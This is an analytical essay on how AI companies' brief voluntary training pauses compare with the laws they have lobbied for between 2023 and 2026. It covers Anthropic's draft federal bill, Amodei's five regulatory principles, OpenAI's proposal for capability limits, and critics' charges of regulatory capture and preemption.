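One view is that AI companies have disproved their own excuse that competition prevents them from holding back. TechRadar points out that they already control their research schedules and release dates. OpenAI stopped training twice in two months and still had more demand than it could serve. Anthropic delayed its next model while competitors were free to advance, and its shares went up. When the Future of Life Institute asked every lab in 2023 to pause large training runs for six months, none did. Three years later, two of the leaders had each held back for weeks without an agreement or a law, so competition does not make all unilateral restraint impossible.

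However, few developers make the claim in that form. Anthropic argued in June that a lone pause would achieve little because someone else would take the lead. The short pauses do not test this argument, because they ended, or will end, before a rival could gain a lasting advantage.

The other verdict is that the restraint has been too brief and has involved too little sacrifice to count. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He wants developers to stop unilaterally and say publicly why, a position that others dispute. Amodei himself writes, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

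The restraint counts for something, because even a short delay gives some idea of what developers would lose from a longer one.

 

A developer would provide much better evidence if it held back for 60 to 90 days after each new model with no promise from its competitors, or if it continued a delay after a rival had clearly moved ahead. Anthropic has said it may extend its delay beyond January. If a competitor releases a much stronger model before then, deciding to extend the delay will be harder than deciding to wait the first six weeks.

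## What AI developers have asked governments for

The developers that held back for a few weeks in 2026 also asked for laws that would require all developers to hold back for longer. Such requests are easier to judge when compared with bills. A company gives up nothing by praising regulation in a speech, but a bill sets out whom it covers, who inspects, and what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

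### Licences, then bills

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety rules. A month later Time magazine published a document that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. In it, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The Act's heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems, so OpenAI was asking to keep its main product out of that category. A company can want strict rules for dangerous future models and light ones for the models it sells today without contradicting itself, but in 2023 only the European rules were close to becoming law.

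In 2024, American developers took positions on California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, and legislators accepted several, including one that narrowed the state attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

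A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat developers that had joined comparable European or federal schemes as already complying. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Anthropic also supported similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). He explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would provide evidence for better laws later. The argument is reasonable, and it also suited Anthropic, which already published its safety procedures.

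The companies also differed on whether federal law should preempt state rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That summer Congress considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Amodei publicly opposed the proposal, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

Political donations followed the same division. Leading the Future, a campaign committee that opposes a patchwork of state rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money rather than the company's. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that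 supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Donations are better evidence than speeches of which policies a donor wants, but they don't show the donor's motives.

### From disclosure to testing

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. His essay compares frontier models to aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until they pass technical tests. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted to confine this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

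Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the framework covered only companies that developed very large models and had either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion.

Many of the companies' staff also wanted restraint. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers backed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that raised the problem of competitive pressure. Their view deserves some weight because they experience the pressure directly and do not set lobbying strategy, but many of them probably own shares in their employers and so have a financial interest.

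That summer Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). FINRA can fine or expel its members under the supervision of a federal agency, and most brokers must belong to it by law. An AI body with those powers would avoid the weaknesses of Responsible Care, whose early members faced neither inspection nor expulsion. But the largest developers would presumably have a lot of influence over its rules.

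In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, and Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports Bores' complaint that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Bores had reason to dislike OpenAI, whose president had helped fund a campaign against him, but readers can check his charge against the state records. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, such as a formal policy on disclosing serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company did not have such a policy yet and called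 this "the big issue".

### Anthropic's October draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own.

Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would assess each developer regularly. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that developers could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department.

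To stop the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a foreseeable disaster was imminent, in which the model would kill or severely injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use.

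The figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from California's SB 53, where they define the risks that a developer must assess and disclose, so setting them high limits the paperwork. In Anthropic's draft, they also defined when the government could act. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused damage on that scale. The test concerned future harm, so officials would not have had to wait for a disaster, but they would have had to prove that one was near. The draft no longer included automated research, the fourth danger in Amodei's June essay, as a ground for stopping a model.

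The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. That wording leaves room for a strong federal law to override state rules, so whether the draft fit Anthropic's position depended on how strong the draft was.

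Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a July House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The Act would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier version would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group complained even then that the bill did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

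Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules and less power to shut a model down in an emergency, but he preferred its approach to auditors, who would work continuously and see more. Hashim (2026) was harsher, arguing in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was and could forestall stronger laws later. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the timing because he thought Anthropic was trying to get preemption through a Republican Congress while it still could.

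Within four days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### The statements of 30 November

ChatGPT turned four on 30 November 2026, and within hours of each other the leaders of three developers called for limits on AI. Amodei's essay was the most specific. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for legislation:

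- **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess a new frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or an approved third party would carry out the tests. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could stop its release, training or internal use under clear procedures.
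- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- **A waiting period.** A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- **Standards that rise with capability.** The authorities could block the training or use of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

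The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. The table compares the November principles with Anthropic's two earlier proposals.

| | June framework | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Developers of the most powerful models | Companies at or near the frontier |
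| What the government could stop | Deployment | Release or deployment | Release, training or internal use |
| On what grounds | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Imminent danger of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, from three causes | Unacceptable risk, or safety that lags behind capability |
| Who decides | The government, after third-party tests | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The authorities, under clear procedures |
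| State laws | Full authority unless there is a strong federal law | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Free to be stricter in most areas |

Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He reasoned that one company going back on its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). The potters of 1863 worried about employers who would never sign an agreement, while Amodei also worries about developers that sign and then withdraw.

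American law cannot bind Chinese developers, so Amodei asks the United States to slow them by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the reason he had given in his September essay, which is that Chinese projects will overtake American companies if the American companies slow down by more than their lead. If every wait of 60 to 90 days delayed progress by its full length, a lead of six to twelve months would be gone after two to six generations of models. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. His argument therefore depends on the export controls, which would also handicap Anthropic's foreign competitors.

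Altman and Brockman made a much less definite proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They asked for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

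To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of about 8, and one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of about 4, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and OpenAI has begun to publish its own scores even though they are commercially sensitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Publication would help rivals see how fast each is moving, which matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

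But two companies' perplexity scores are comparable only if both test on the same text and neither has trained its model on it. Later stages of training can also make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. No score marks the point where a model becomes too clever for people to control, so somebody would have to choose a limit.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit. The post asks developers to agree on the limits. Without a law, such an agreement could conflict with the competition rules that make a joint pause risky.

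Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact under which humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview the same week that "there is no path forward without regulation". *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports both remarks. In these remarks, neither man specified a duty, a threshold or an enforcer, so almost any law could satisfy what they asked for.

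### Rules that giants can afford

JD Vance, the American vice president, has said that AI companies are "begging the government to regulate them". Some critics see this as a reason to refuse. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. He described risk assessments, audits and evaluators as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab whose product is one family of models. He said the plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building for themselves.

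This argument about fixed compliance costs also arose in the potteries, and the main reply to it is to exempt companies below a certain size. Suppose that compliance costs any covered developer $30 million a year. Under the June framework, a start-up that earned $100 million from AI and spent $200 million on research would pay nothing. A company just above the revenue threshold would pay 6 per cent of its AI revenue, and one that earned $50 billion would pay 0.06 per cent. The smallest covered companies would pay the largest share of their revenue, but they would still be large businesses. For a newcomer that spent $1 billion a year on research, compliance would add only 3 per cent to that spending. A delay of several months or a refusal of permission would hinder such a company more than the cost of the audits.

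Whether the rules would cover Sacks's custom models depends on the drafting. A business that trains its own small model is nowhere near the frontier, but a careless definition could make a business that adapts someone else's very large model responsible for the whole model. The November principles cover companies at or near the frontier, and a court would need something more exact, such as the figures in the June framework. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned that smaller models are dangerous too, particularly those that anyone can download and alter. A high threshold weakens the charge of regulatory capture but leaves those models uncovered.

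Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, accepts that the rules target only frontier labs but objects that labs with many lawyers will write them and use them to keep others out. He also says that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI and none to controlling the officials who could switch it off. His remarks were reported by a partisan site, in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Limiting the rules to labs above a threshold resolves neither objection. The October draft did restrict the officials by requiring a judge's order, which was one reason safety advocates attacked it.

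In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf supports regulation but distrusts the person asking for it. He agrees that commercial incentives are causing a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Limiting the pace of AI development can protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect.

The waiting period could help the leading developer's rivals catch up or protect its lead, depending on how "greatly improved capabilities" is defined. If a model must be greatly improved over every existing model, only the leader would have to wait, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. If it must only be greatly improved over the developer's own last model, every developer would have to wait, and the leader would keep its lead. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier,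 which is closer to the first definition.

In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic then delayed its next model by six weeks, and Sacks repeated the accusation on the day it announced the delay. He could fairly object that six weeks is short, but he had not said how long a delay would be enough, so no delay could clearly have met his challenge.

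### Broad preemption and liability

In reply to the charge of capture, Amodei also wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says existing liability should remain too, so a developer that followed every rule but failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the harm it caused.

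Both positions count against the suspicion that Anthropic wants a weak law to protect itself, because a company with that aim would ask for preemption of state laws and for immunity if it complied. The positions are less relevant to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals, since stricter state laws could burden those rivals even more.

In its case for preemption, the technology industry uses the argument about fixed costs against state regulation. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association, told a conference in December that inconsistent state rules could particularly burden smaller businesses, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) likewise argues that a federal framework must preempt state laws because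 a patchwork is costly and confusing. These arguments are strong for ordinary consumer products but weaker for rules on frontier models, because the few companies that build them can afford to comply with fifty different state laws.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the same conference that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. He still opposed the three-year preemption in the House bill, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Mowshowitz takes the opposite view of how to divide the work. He would accept federal preemption on everyday matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but wants states to be free to respond on frontier safety.

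### Too weak to matter

Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, said that Amodei's waiting periods were too short and that nothing in his plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports both responses.

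Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can test a model well enough to make such a law work. Scientists cannot reliably determine what a model might do in future, so an official might approve a dangerous one. They fear "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on as before with government approval. Sacks also warns of regulatory capture, but he thinks the rules would be too heavy for small firms, whereas Westover and Sheffield think they would be too light for large ones.

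Mowshowitz supports all the principles he discusses, but expects companies to follow their letter rather than their spirit. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from the safety policy it follows. If the developer that campaigned for the law did this, a reluctant one could do less. He also doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Amodei's principles partly address this problem, because embedded evaluators could compare a report with what happens inside the company, and the authorities could stop a model rather than only read reports about it.

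### What the requests suggest about motives

Anthropic passes several of the checks on motive. It accepted outside evaluators and began a short waiting period before any law required either. Its November principles include inspection and real penalties, and its thresholds exempt the start-ups that a fixed cost would hurt most. It also supported three state laws that applied to it.

The October draft is evidence on the other side, because it would have displaced parts of those same state laws and appeared when a stronger bill was already before the House. Bullock praised the November essay but wrote that Anthropic had so far used its influence to support "exactly one federal bill", which contained none of what the essay describes. He does not believe the company wrote a weak bill by accident.

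Distrust of the government could explain part of the draft. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. In June it used export controls to make the company suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, then lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. A company with that experience has good reason to want judicial checks on the executive's powers, and Bullock accepts that even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit them. But distrust does not explain why the draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure and audits, since those rules gave the president no power.

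Anthropic's change of position on preemption between October and November is hard to interpret. Before the midterm elections on 3 November, it had already promised to revise the draft, so the result did not cause that first retreat. But Democrats, who mostly resist preemption, then won both houses of Congress, so by 30 November the company was giving up something it was unlikely to get.

OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its requests. It paused training, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it publishes a measure of its progress that helps its rivals. But in its November post it proposed no inspector and no penalty, and Bores says it fought compulsory audits in the states. OpenAI may want a single national law instead of fifty state laws, which is consistent with everything it has said since 2024. Or it may want no binding audits at all and prefer to call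 for them where they are unlikely to pass. It could settle the question by supporting a federal bill that makes audits compulsory and lets states keep their own.

Google DeepMind has asked for a regulator with members and rules, and more recently for a global principle. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. The requests could still be sincere, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if it wanted regulation. Hassabis's proposal for a body like FINRA is better evidence of sincerity than his later endorsement of the principle, because members of such a body could lose their right to operate.

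The checks can hardly be applied to Microsoft's position. Suleyman said that regulation was necessary but did not say which regulation, and that statement is consistent with every motive for wanting a law.

All four companies also had a reason to support some regulation in the autumn of 2026, whether or not they thought it was a good idea. Berkowitz suggested in September that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen. Voters were alarmed, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and the Sanders bill would have made the most advanced models illegal. A company that expected a strict law would have wanted to help write it. This motive explains the timing of the requests better than their content, because a company that only wanted to avoid a crackdown had little reason to suggest that officials should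 be able to stop its training runs.

### Where legislation stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. VandeHei and Allen wrote that there were no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks between Amodei's first and second essays on pacing.

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their work. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress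 meets will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Amodei's requests on China are closest to becoming law. He supports three bills on chip exports, and members of both parties want to add provisions from all three to the annual defence bill. The leaders of both parties in the House favour adding chip restrictions to it. One of the three bills would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. These measures would burden Anthropic's Chinese rivals and the American chipmaker Nvidia, but would require nothing of Anthropic.

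Trahan is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new ones. These changes would bring it close to several of Amodei's principles. Amodei has promised to make it a top priority to pass as much of his plan as possible, but Bullock has predicted that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills in practice. Once Trahan introduces the new text, Anthropic and OpenAI will have to decide whether to support it.
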